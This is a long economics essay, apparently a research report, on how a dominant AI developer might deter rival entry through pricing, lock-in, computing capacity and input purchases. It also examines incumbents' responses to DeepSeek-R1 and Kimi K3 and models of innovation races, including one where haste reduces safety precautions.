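Nothing in these prices or in Anthropic's accounts shows an intent to keep rivals out. Better evidence would be an internal document comparing a planned price with what a newcomer could afford to charge, or a price cut soon after an outsider ordered chips. A monopolist would have more reason to set a limit price than today's leaders do, because it would keep the whole benefit of deterring entry.

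### Lock-in instead of low prices

Developers may have a better way to protect their profits than setting token prices high or low. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of running a model towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more token. They start from Bertrand competition, the kind of price war in Stiglitz's model, which leaves developers no money for research or data centres.

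They think AI comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. Several companies sell similar models at similar cost to customers anywhere in the world, and software tools make it easy to send a request to a different model. Cheaper models from trailing developers would undermine any agreement to keep prices high.

Thin margins could not support the industry's investments. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections that companies will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5%, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover that investment in five years. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current output.

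They therefore expect developers to earn their profits from products that are harder to leave than a bare model, such as an assistant that remembers a company's documents and past decisions, contracts that commit a customer to a certain amount of spending, and AI features inside software the customer already uses. An agent that works with every team in a company might learn so much about the business that replacing it would be very difficult. Enterprise software firms have used similar methods to keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

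The prediction about marginal cost is open to challenge. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of computing power to keep margins high, although Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. Their claim that models are largely interchangeable conflicts with Demirer and colleagues' finding that no model dominates across all uses. The prediction also depends on there being several companies at the frontier. A lone leader would face Bertrand competition only on work that followers' models could do equally well.

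Their case for lock-in applies to a lone leader too. In the limit-pricing example, suppose customers would switch to an entrant only if it charged 10 less than the incumbent. The incumbent could then deter entry by selling 26 units instead of 36. The limit price would rise from 64 to 74, and the incumbent would earn 624, almost the full monopoly profit. A dominant developer with loyal customers could keep nearly all its rents, and the slack that comes with them, without charging low prices.

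Lock-in still seems weak at the end of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data concentrate on one model, but they seem to have tried others first. Narayanan and Kapur note that large customers will insist on being able to move their data, and that OpenAI's GPT store failed to create a marketplace that tied users to ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft have an advantage here because they can add AI to office software that companies already pay for. The OECD warns that such bundling can make a market harder to enter even while model prices fall.

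## Can building computing capacity early keep rivals out?

A low price does little by itself to deter entry, because the incumbent can change it as soon as someone enters. An investment in data centres is harder to reverse, so if a dominant developer built enough of them early, an outsider might expect to lose money by entering. Economists call this capacity preemption.

### When capacity makes a threat believable

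*Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) argued that existing firms deter entry when they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable. Some of that capacity may stand idle while nobody enters.

In the limit-price example, demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 50 to supply, entry costs 49, and an incumbent that sells 36 units leaves an entrant with no profit. Suppose 10 of the 50 pays for capacity and 40 for running it. In Spence's model, the incumbent builds 36 units of capacity but sells only 30, at a price of 70, and outsiders expect it to use the other six if anyone enters. It earns 540, compared with 504 from selling all 36 at the limit price of 64.

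In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1980, Avinash Dixit asked whether the incumbent would use its spare capacity after entry. He noted that an incumbent will try to influence what an outsider expects to happen after entering. In the example, the idle units give an outsider no reason to stay out. If it enters and the two firms settle into Cournot competition, the incumbent will sell about 23 units, because running more would cost 40 each and push the price down. The entrant will earn 178, far more than the entry cost.

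Capacity therefore deters entry only if its cost is sunk and large enough that the incumbent would still produce a lot after entry. Suppose instead that, of the cost of 50 per unit, 30 pays for capacity and 20 for running it. The incumbent builds 36 units of capacity at a sunk cost of 1,080. If an entrant then sells 7 units, the price falls to 57, and the incumbent earns 252 by using all its capacity. Cutting its output to 21.5 units would raise the price to 71.5 but reduce its profit to 27, because it has already paid for the idle capacity. Full output is the incumbent's best reply, so the entrant can only break even.

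If the incumbent could recover the 30 it spent on each unit it left idle, it would cut its output to about 17 after entry. The entrant would then earn 278, so the threat would not keep it out.

Deterrence is also more profitable in this example. The incumbent earns 504 by keeping the rival out. If it lets the rival in, it earns at most 312.5, by building and selling 25 units.

The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain why an incumbent can't strengthen its threat simply by building more capacity. In their example, the incumbent would never use more than 36.7 units after entry, however many it had. An outsider would earn at least 44 against that output, so it would enter if entry cost 40.

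In Dixit's model, the incumbent uses all its capacity even when nobody enters. A data centre can therefore deter entry without any idle capacity. Later economists found cases where idle capacity does help deter entry. For example, *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues, 2000) finds that an incumbent may hold idle capacity when firms first choose their capacity and then compete on price.

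### Investments that make an incumbent softer

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies an investment as making the incumbent tough if it reduces an entrant's potential earnings, and soft if it increases them. An incumbent that wants to deter entry should spend more than usual on investments that make it tough and less on those that make it soft.

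Cutting running costs usually makes a firm tough. Ellison's *Strategic Investment* gives an example of the opposite, in which a firm promises to refund its early customers the difference if it later sells to anyone else for less. Suppose the incumbent has made this promise to buyers of 20 units at a price of 64. Cutting the price to 57 would then cost it 140 in refunds, so it would be less willing to fight an entrant.

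If a rival will enter anyway, an incumbent can hurt itself by committing to compete aggressively. When firms compete on price, the rival responds by cutting its own price, and both earn less. The incumbent may do better by staying small and unthreatening, a strategy known as the "puppy-dog ploy." A dominant AI developer that expected entry whatever it did might therefore have reason to build less computing capacity.

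### DuPont and other chemical makers

The best-known industrial case is DuPont's expansion in titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint, paper and plastic. DuPont had about 30% of the American market in 1972 and much lower costs than its competitors. It planned to build enough capacity to capture most of the growth in demand over the next decade, and expected its share to reach 56% by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985.

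The FTC (1980) examined whether DuPont's conduct was an illegal attempt to monopolize. DuPont had calculated the limit price above which competitors would add capacity, and had considered how they would respond if it delayed a large plant at De Lisle, Mississippi. It went ahead with the plant even though demand turned out weaker than expected. It also refused to license its low-cost technology.

This is unusually direct evidence that a company thought about deterrence. But the FTC found that weak demand had probably kept prices below the limit price anyway, and that DuPont's pricing may have depended more on short-term market conditions. It did not find DuPont's conduct unreasonable, given the company's cost advantage. The competitors were already in the market, so the case shows more about discouraging expansion than about keeping newcomers out.

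*Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* (Rosenbaum) uses market and cost data to show that the low-cost firm in this industry could have stopped its rivals' expansion by building capacity. It is less clear that any firm held idle capacity for that purpose. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) lists three studies that found firms using idle capacity to prevent entry and two that did not. One of those two is *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (Ghemawat, 1984).

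Broader evidence suggests that preemption is uncommon. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) studied 38 chemical products and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry. Incumbents and entrants generally invested in similar ways, which is hard to explain if incumbents were building to keep rivals out.

*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) found that incumbents in highly concentrated industries increased their investment after a newcomer entered. A potential entrant should therefore expect a dominant firm to build in response to entry, even if it has not built in advance.

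### Spending on AI capacity

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026 are far higher, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
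| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this is for AI, and Amazon's total includes its retail business. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

These four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of later spending, made up of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, had committed more than $1 trillion to equipment, energy and leases, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data centre leases that had not yet begun. The totals include some unrelated spending, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

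Executives say they are building to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that the company's cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's finance chief said its spending would support its core business and new AI projects. These statements are weak evidence about motive, because a company trying to exclude rivals would be unwise to say so to investors.

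### Would computing capacity commit a leader?

A dominant developer would find it hard to convince potential rivals that it would keep using all its chips to serve customers after they entered. It could rent some of them out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, or use them to train its next model. Either option makes serving customers more costly, because the developer gives up what the chips would have earned elsewhere.

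The table shows what happens after entry when the incumbent can put idle capacity to another use. As in the earlier case, capacity costs 30 a unit and running it costs 20.

| Value of an idle unit in its next best use | Units the incumbent sells after entry | Entrant's profit after the entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 51 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 129 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 229 |

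Even a modest alternative use for the capacity makes entry profitable, but these numbers leave the incumbent almost no margin. If entry cost 100, the incumbent would need to sell only 30 units to keep the rival out, and its threat would remain credible even if the capacity had an alternative use worth 10. Frontier research is expensive and its cost is almost entirely sunk, so a real leader might have a larger margin than the table suggests.

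While chips are scarce, a leader can easily rent out its spare capacity. In a slump it couldn't, so it would be more likely to use those chips to serve customers at low prices. But an entrant could then rent chips cheaply.

Some data centre commitments are harder to get out of than commitments to the chips inside. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own most of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). Meta plans to rent the site from 2029 for an initial four years and can extend the lease to 20 years. If it leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for any loss. That makes leaving expensive, but it does not oblige Meta to serve customers from the site at low prices.

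Chips also age quickly. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. An entrant that arrives later can buy more efficient chips. If these cut its unit cost in the example from 50 to 40, it would earn 144, nearly three times the entry cost, even if the incumbent ran all 36 units. The incumbent could also upgrade, but it would have to spend more.

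Rapid growth in demand also makes it harder for a leader to keep others out. Suppose demand in the example rises to P = 120 − Q. Even with unlimited capacity, the incumbent would sell only about 43 units after entry, and the entrant would earn 178. The threat would still deter entry only if growth also raised the cost of entry, as Sutton's theory suggests it might.

Growth also gives an outsider a reason to accept early losses to gain a foothold. Robles showed that an incumbent may then need to build capacity early and leave it idle, so that entry looks unprofitable both now and later. Judge Learned Hand described something similar in the 1945 ruling against the aluminium maker Alcoa, which he said was always ready "to face every newcomer with new capacity".

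Many developers are now short of computing power. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Preemption is still possible during a shortage, since capacity in Dixit's model is always fully used. But a leader that can't serve everyone leaves customers for an entrant and has no spare capacity to start a price war.

### Buying up chips, memory and power

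A dominant developer could also keep rivals out by buying inputs they need. Capacity preemption deters an entrant by making it expect low prices, whereas buying up inputs raises the entrant's costs or leaves it unable to serve customers at all, even if the incumbent never uses what it bought.

Capacity preemption helped buyers by bringing the price down to 64, but the incumbent's chip purchases hurt them if they make chips scarce and raise an entrant's costs. Suppose the entrant's unit cost rises from 50 to 60, while the incumbent still pays 50 under older contracts. The limit price then rises from 64 to 74, as it did when customers would switch only for a discount of 10, and the incumbent keeps almost the full monopoly profit.

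Early in the twentieth century, for example, Alcoa got several power companies to promise not to supply electricity to any other aluminium maker. Aluminium production uses so much electricity that these promises could keep out a rival without any change in Alcoa's prices. The government obtained a court decree against the promises in 1912.

Large AI orders might have a similar effect without any such promise. In October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for 900,000 memory wafers a month. Estimates at the time put this at roughly 40% of world production of that type of memory. A small lab would have had the same difficulty buying memory whether OpenAI wanted to exclude it or just expected to need the wafers.

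Hoarding chips would be expensive, because they lose value in storage and their owner gives up the rent they could have earned. High prices also encourage chipmakers to expand, and a chipmaker has good reason to avoid depending on one customer. Power may be easier to keep from rivals, since new power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

So far, the companies with the most computing power have often sold it to competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic while developing models of their own. Google also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, partly because it was building an inventory of its own AI chips to sell. All three companies earn money from cloud computing no matter who has the best model. A dominant developer with no cloud business would have less reason to supply its rivals.

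### Is expected growth a better explanation?

Most of the spending is easier to explain as preparation for growth than as an attempt to deter entry. Customers already want more computing power than suppliers can deliver, so a company with no interest in deterring entry would also build. Challengers are building too, including Oracle, which does not make a leading model but was the first large technology company whose spending on AI data centres turned its free cash flow negative. As with the chemical makers Lieberman studied, similar behaviour by leaders and challengers suggests a common motive.

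Several companies are building computing capacity on a large scale, so if one of them deterred entry, the others would benefit too, as with limit pricing. They are probably spending partly in response to one another. A company that expects its competitors to expand may build early to avoid losing customers, without giving much thought to potential entrants.

DuPont's documents show that expected growth and deterrence can both influence the same decision. Either motive could lead a firm to accept heavy losses now in the hope of profit later. As the FTC noted about DuPont, if such losses were treated as a sign of deterrence, any investment that reduced a monopolist's short-term profits would look suspicious.

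Idle capacity would be better evidence that a leader was trying to keep rivals out if it refused to rent that capacity to customers offering good prices. Even then, the chips might be waiting for electricity or reserved for periods of heavy use. An internal study of how many rivals would enter if the company delayed a data centre would be stronger evidence of its motive.

Exclusive supply contracts would be easier to interpret. *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describes a 1987 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a buyer values a product at 1 and the incumbent can make it for 0.5. An entrant's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the entrant wins the sale half the time. The incumbent can instead offer a contract under which the buyer pays 0.75, or a penalty of 0.5 if it buys elsewhere. The entrant must then charge 0.25 or less to win the sale,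 so it succeeds only a quarter of the time. The buyer is no worse off on average, and the incumbent's expected profit rises from 0.25 to about 0.31.

A supplier's contract could include the same kind of penalty. If a chipmaker or power company had to pay the leader for supplying anyone else, an entrant would have to offer a price high enough to cover that payment. An ordinary order for chips, however large, leaves the chipmaker free to sell the rest of its output to the leader's rivals.

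## What did incumbents do when DeepSeek-R1 appeared?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek already sold language models, though most people had overlooked it, and it faced several incumbents rather than one dominant firm. R1 is therefore a case of actual competition rather than potential entry, but it is still the best recent example of how leading AI developers react when a cheap rival appears sooner than expected.

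### What R1 offered, and at what price

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens through its API, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

R1 and o1 were close in quality. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek quoted scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and that o1 scored higher on six. Developers tend to publish scores that make their own models look good, so o1 was probably somewhat better overall. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier.

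Epoch AI attributes most of the price gap between o1 and R1 to OpenAI's large markup on o1, though R1 may also have been cheaper to run. If the markup was that large, the prospect of rivals catching up had not kept o1's price close to its running cost. We would expect this if the frontier is hard to contest until a rival has caught up. However, the markup was not all rent, because it also had to help pay for OpenAI's research.

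An open licence also limits what an incumbent can achieve by cutting prices. OpenAI could have matched DeepSeek's price and perhaps driven DeepSeek out of business, but other companies would still have had R1's weights and could have kept selling the model.

### The $6 million model

According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had spent $5.6 million to train V3, the base model from which it then made R1. Because of that figure, many people took R1 as proof that a frontier model cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing its chip time at a market rent, but Data Center Dynamics points out that the company did not rent the servers and that this was not its only training run.

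Epoch AI checked the reported V3 training cost and found it plausible. The run used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 55 days, which comes to $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1 took further training by trial and error, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $1 million. Neither figure includes experiments, salaries or overheads.

Those omissions matter a great deal to potential entrants. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $1 billion, and concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. He also said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the gap in the cost of final training runs was much smaller than the press suggested. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play R1 down, but his point about total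 spending fits what is known about other developers, whose final runs account for a small part of their research computing.

### Who did what

The table lists the main responses in order. Several of them were under way before R1 came out.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Response | Type | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | OpenAI | Promised better models and earlier releases | Product | No |
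| 29 January | Meta | Kept its plan to invest $60–65 billion in 2025 | Investment | Yes |
| 29 January | Meta | Reaffirmed its commitment to open models | Openness | Yes |
| 29 January | Anthropic | Argued for tighter export controls on chips | Lobbying | Yes, though R1 prompted the essay |
| 31 January | OpenAI | Released o3-mini, far cheaper than o1 | Product, price | Yes, but the price may not have been |
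| 31 January | OpenAI | Gave free users a reasoning model | Price | Unclear |
| 31 January | OpenAI | Said it needed a new open-source strategy | Openness | No |
| 4 February | Alphabet | Announced $75 billion of investment for 2025 | Investment | Unclear |
| 5 February | Google | Released Gemini 2.0 Flash generally and previewed Flash-Lite | Product, price | Flash yes, Flash-Lite unclear |
| August | OpenAI | Released two open-weight models | Openness | Probably not |

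OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 on the evening of 27 January. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes his post, which called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added "we will pull up some releases" without naming them.

OpenAI released o3-mini soon after R1 appeared, but the timing does not suggest a response to R1, because OpenAI had already planned the release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*, Altman had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, he said it was a couple of weeks away, and it arrived on schedule.

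R1 may have had more influence on the terms of o3-mini's release. McKay, in *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*, reports that o3-mini cost 93% less per token than o1. That is a little over $4 per million output tokens, about twice R1's price. OpenAI (2025) said the model matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at its medium setting. The company also let free users try a reasoning model for the first time and tripled the daily message limit for some subscribers. We would expect concessions like these from a firm with a new low-priced competitor. But o3-mini was also a smaller model that cost less to run, and OpenAI had been cutting prices since GPT-4.

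Google's prices are even weaker evidence. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had unveiled Gemini 2.0 Flash in December and would make it generally available the next day. Google also introduced Flash-Lite alongside it, calling it its "most cost-efficient model yet" (Google, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone*, quotes Google's explanation that Flash-Lite was better than the older 1.5 Flash at the same cost, so Google had improved what customers got without cutting the price.

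There was no general price war in the weeks after R1's release. OpenAI cut the price of o3, its next large reasoning model, by 80% in June 2025. By then nearly five months had passed and Google was also selling a strong reasoning model, so little of the cut can be attributed to R1.

The change in attitude to openness is easier to trace to R1. In a question-and-answer session on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed, that open source wasn't its highest priority, and that he expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years. He also credited R1 with persuading him to show users more of a model's reasoning, which R1 displayed and o1 had largely hidden. OpenAI made that change to o3-mini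 within a week. It released open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, about six months later.

Meta was already giving its models away. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the news about DeepSeek had made him more convinced that an American open model should become the world standard. He also hoped to copy some of DeepSeek's methods. Incumbents could learn from R1 as easily as anyone else because DeepSeek had published its weights and a technical report.

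Anthropic's public response was about policy. Amodei argued that export controls mattered even more after R1, because only a shortage of chips could stop China from matching American AI in 2026 or 2027. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. His stated reason was national security, but controls that keep chips from Chinese developers also protect Anthropic from some of its most likely competitors. OpenAI said it was working with Microsoft to identify two accounts that might have distilled its models.

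All these companies were competing with one another as well as with DeepSeek, so it is hard to tell what caused any single response. A dominant developer would have had no comparable rival, so competition with one could not have explained a sudden price cut. It might also have been slower to cut prices, since it would have lost revenue from customers who would have stayed at the old price.

### Spending went up

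Investors initially expected R1 to reduce spending on chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* describes this as the largest one-day loss for any American company. Broadcom's shares fell more than 19%, according to Fortune (2025). By then R1 had been available for a week and V3 for a month.

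Nvidia's customers did not cut back. Meta planned to invest more in 2025 than the $39 billion it invested in 2024 (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024 and well above the roughly $58 billion analysts had expected (Cyprus Mail, 2025). It eventually spent $91.4 billion (Fortune, 2026), and both companies planned to spend far more in 2026.

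Amodei's essay explains why a cheaper method can lead to more spending. If a $10 million training run produces a model that can do 40% of important coding tasks, a method that doubles efficiency would let a developer build the same model for $5 million. In his experience, developers still spend the $10 million and get a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much more. Altman took a similar view. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) quotes him as saying that more computing power was "more important now than ever before".

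Zuckerberg was less certain and told investors it was too early to say what R1 meant for infrastructure. But he pointed out that reasoning models use a lot of computing power each time they answer, so a company with a profitable business could afford to offer better answers than one without. This is an argument for using rents to stay ahead of cheaper followers.

We can't tell how much of the increase was due to R1, because Meta had settled its plan before the crash, most of the money was for its existing business, and demand for computing was growing quickly in any case. But the figures do rule out the idea that a low-cost follower would make incumbents cut back.

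Nvidia's shares passed their earlier level on 18 February, according to The Japan Times (2025). They fell much further in April, to $86.62, but this came just after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs (Fast Company, 2025). By late June they had reached a record, and Nvidia was worth $3.8 trillion, according to Vlastelica's *Nvidia breakout puts $4 trillion market value within reach* (2025).

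Nvidia's recovery reflects expected demand for chips, so it provides little evidence of whether R1 reduced the rents of AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time, but OpenAI's investors do not seem to have been worried, since they valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, nearly twice its value the previous October.

### Safety testing

There is little evidence on whether R1 affected incumbents' safety testing. OpenAI said it used the same approach to external testing and safety evaluation for o3-mini as for o1. It released o3-mini on a schedule set before R1 appeared, so it had no need to shorten its tests in response.

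The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers days instead of months to evaluate new models. The newspaper linked this to competitive pressure, but OpenAI was also racing Google, Meta and xAI, so R1's role is unknown. But in July, OpenAI postponed the open-weight models that were its response to DeepSeek so that it could run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back after releasing them.

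### From R1 to Kimi K3

Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They gave no usage figures, and the claim is surely too strong, because DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in America. But R1 probably took little paid work from the incumbents. If so, the incumbents were responding mainly to what DeepSeek might do next, and the episode is slightly more informative about potential entry than it first appears.

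Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was a more serious substitute. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on an Artificial Analysis ranking and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was much cheaper than American models but more expensive than other Chinese ones. Cloutier and colleagues judged it capable of much of the coding and agent work that had made Anthropic rich. They also reported that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

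In January 2025, investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. In the summer of 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, the fear was instead that open models would turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading labs' margins. As one sign of competition for customers, they mentioned that developers were handing out "usage resets," which restore a subscriber's used-up allowance. A company can give these away for a week without committing to a lower price.

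Chinese models had also moved closer to American ones in price. R1 had cost about 1/27 as much as o1, but Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

After R1, OpenAI showed more of its models' reasoning and released open weights, but the leading developers later became more guarded. In the months after Kimi K3, Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to extract and OpenAI strengthened its defences against distillation. Kimi K3 may have added to the urgency, but OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since the week Nvidia's shares crashed.

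## Does the threat of entry make a leader race on capabilities?

When R1 and Kimi K3 appeared, the leading developers were already racing one another. A dominant developer, by contrast, would have no rival at its own level. Economic theories conflict on whether the threat of such a rival would make it work faster.

### Why a monopolist may hold back

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the invention replaces profit the monopolist already earns. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the later work on this "replacement effect".

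Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 50, as in the limit-price example, so a monopolist earns 625. A patentable method that cuts the unit cost to 30 would raise the monopolist's profit to 1,225, a gain of 600. If competition had already pushed the price down to 50, an inventor with the same method could charge just under 50, supply the whole market and earn almost 1,000, much more than the monopolist would gain.

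### Why a threatened monopolist may race

Arrow's monopolist had no competition in research. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery let an outsider compete for the patent. Whoever spends more on research gets it, and the outsider can't enter without it. If the outsider wins, it shares the market with the incumbent, which still has the old method. Under Cournot competition, the profits before research costs are:

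| Who gets the new method | Incumbent's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 625 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 1,225 | 0 |
| The outsider | 100 | 900 |

The incumbent would spend up to 1,125 to win, since winning brings it 1,225 instead of 100. The outsider would spend no more than 900. The incumbent outbids the outsider whenever

monopoly profit > incumbent's duopoly profit + entrant's duopoly profit

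In this example, a monopolist earns 1,225, while two competing firms earn 100 + 900 = 1,000. Two competing firms usually earn less in total than one firm could alone, so the monopolist would lose more from entry than the entrant would gain.

The threat of entry nearly doubles the value of the invention to the incumbent, from 600 to 1,125. But the incumbent has to spend just over 900 to win, which leaves it with a profit of about 325, roughly half of what it earned before. The race can therefore use up much of a leader's rent even if nobody enters.

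Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research spending buys only a chance of success. Suppose a new method cuts the unit cost to zero and makes the old method worthless, so that the winner earns 2,500 and the loser earns nothing. The incumbent gains 2,500 by winning if the outsider would otherwise have succeeded, but only 1,875 if nobody would have, because it would then have kept its existing profit of 625. If the outsider has a 20% chance of success, winning is worth 2,000 on average to the incumbent. Winning is worth 2,500 to the outsider, which has no existing profit to lose and so invests more.

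Reinganum's result may not hold if the old technology is still a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert notes that in plausible examples of this kind, the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

The incumbent might also buy the invention instead of racing for it. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that if firms can sell patents, an outsider that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, both firms would gain if the outsider sold its patent to the incumbent for any price between 900 and 1,125. A dominant AI developer could do something similar through licence-and-hire deals like those that removed Inflection and Adept as competitors.

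Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that the replacement effect disappears if anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit to its research spending first. Outsiders keep joining until another entrant would expect no profit, so someone will probably make the invention soon whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent can't preserve its old profit by waiting, and it has more reason to invest than any outsider.

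Frontier AI fits Gilbert and Newbery's model in one respect, since older AI models remain good enough for a lot of routine work. But a leader can't get exclusive rights to a capability, and outspending one outsider would not keep out the next. By racing, it can protect only the few months when nobody else sells a model as good as its newest. The leader therefore has a strong reason to race if an outsider is about to release a better model, but a much weaker one if outsiders can only copy.

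### Evidence from British factories

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied 5,161 British establishments from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry by the share of an industry's workers employed at new foreign-owned plants, which were likely to use the best available technology. They measured an industry's distance from the frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

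Foreign firms may choose industries where local firms are weak, which would distort a simple comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in entry caused by policies such as the European single market and British privatisations. The table shows the effect of raising the entry measure by half a percentage point.

| British industry's distance from the American frontier | Change in incumbents' annual productivity growth |
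|---|---|
| Close (10th percentile) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Median | +0.7 points |
| Far (90th percentile) | −0.6 points |

These effects are large, given that productivity grew by only about 1% a year on average. Patents at 174 listed companies followed the same pattern, which suggests that incumbents near the frontier were inventing more, not just copying the newcomers. Aghion and colleagues argue that a firm near the frontier can survive entry by innovating, while a firm far behind expects to lose anyway and has less reason to try.

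A leading AI lab is at the frontier, so by this reasoning the threat of entry should make it work harder. But the type of entrant matters. New British-owned plants, which were probably less advanced than the foreign ones, had no detectable effect on incumbents. A dominant developer might likewise respond strongly to a well-funded lab that could match its next model, and hardly at all to a company running an older open-weight model.

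The study is only indirect evidence about potential entry, because Aghion and colleagues couldn't observe the threat of entry and used actual entry instead. Higher factory productivity also differs from an earlier release of an AI model.

### When haste is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which haste can cause a disaster. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

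Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can draw level only by reducing its safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to compete as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can choose s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least e. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster. If the lead is 0.25, the second team would have to give up a quarter of all possible precautions to catch up.

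| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The second team can be an outsider that has not started yet, as long as the leader knows what that outsider could do. In this model, a dominant developer takes full precautions if potential entrants are far enough behind, and reduces its precautions as the gap narrows. The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because the model has only one prize, as Stiglitz's patent race did.

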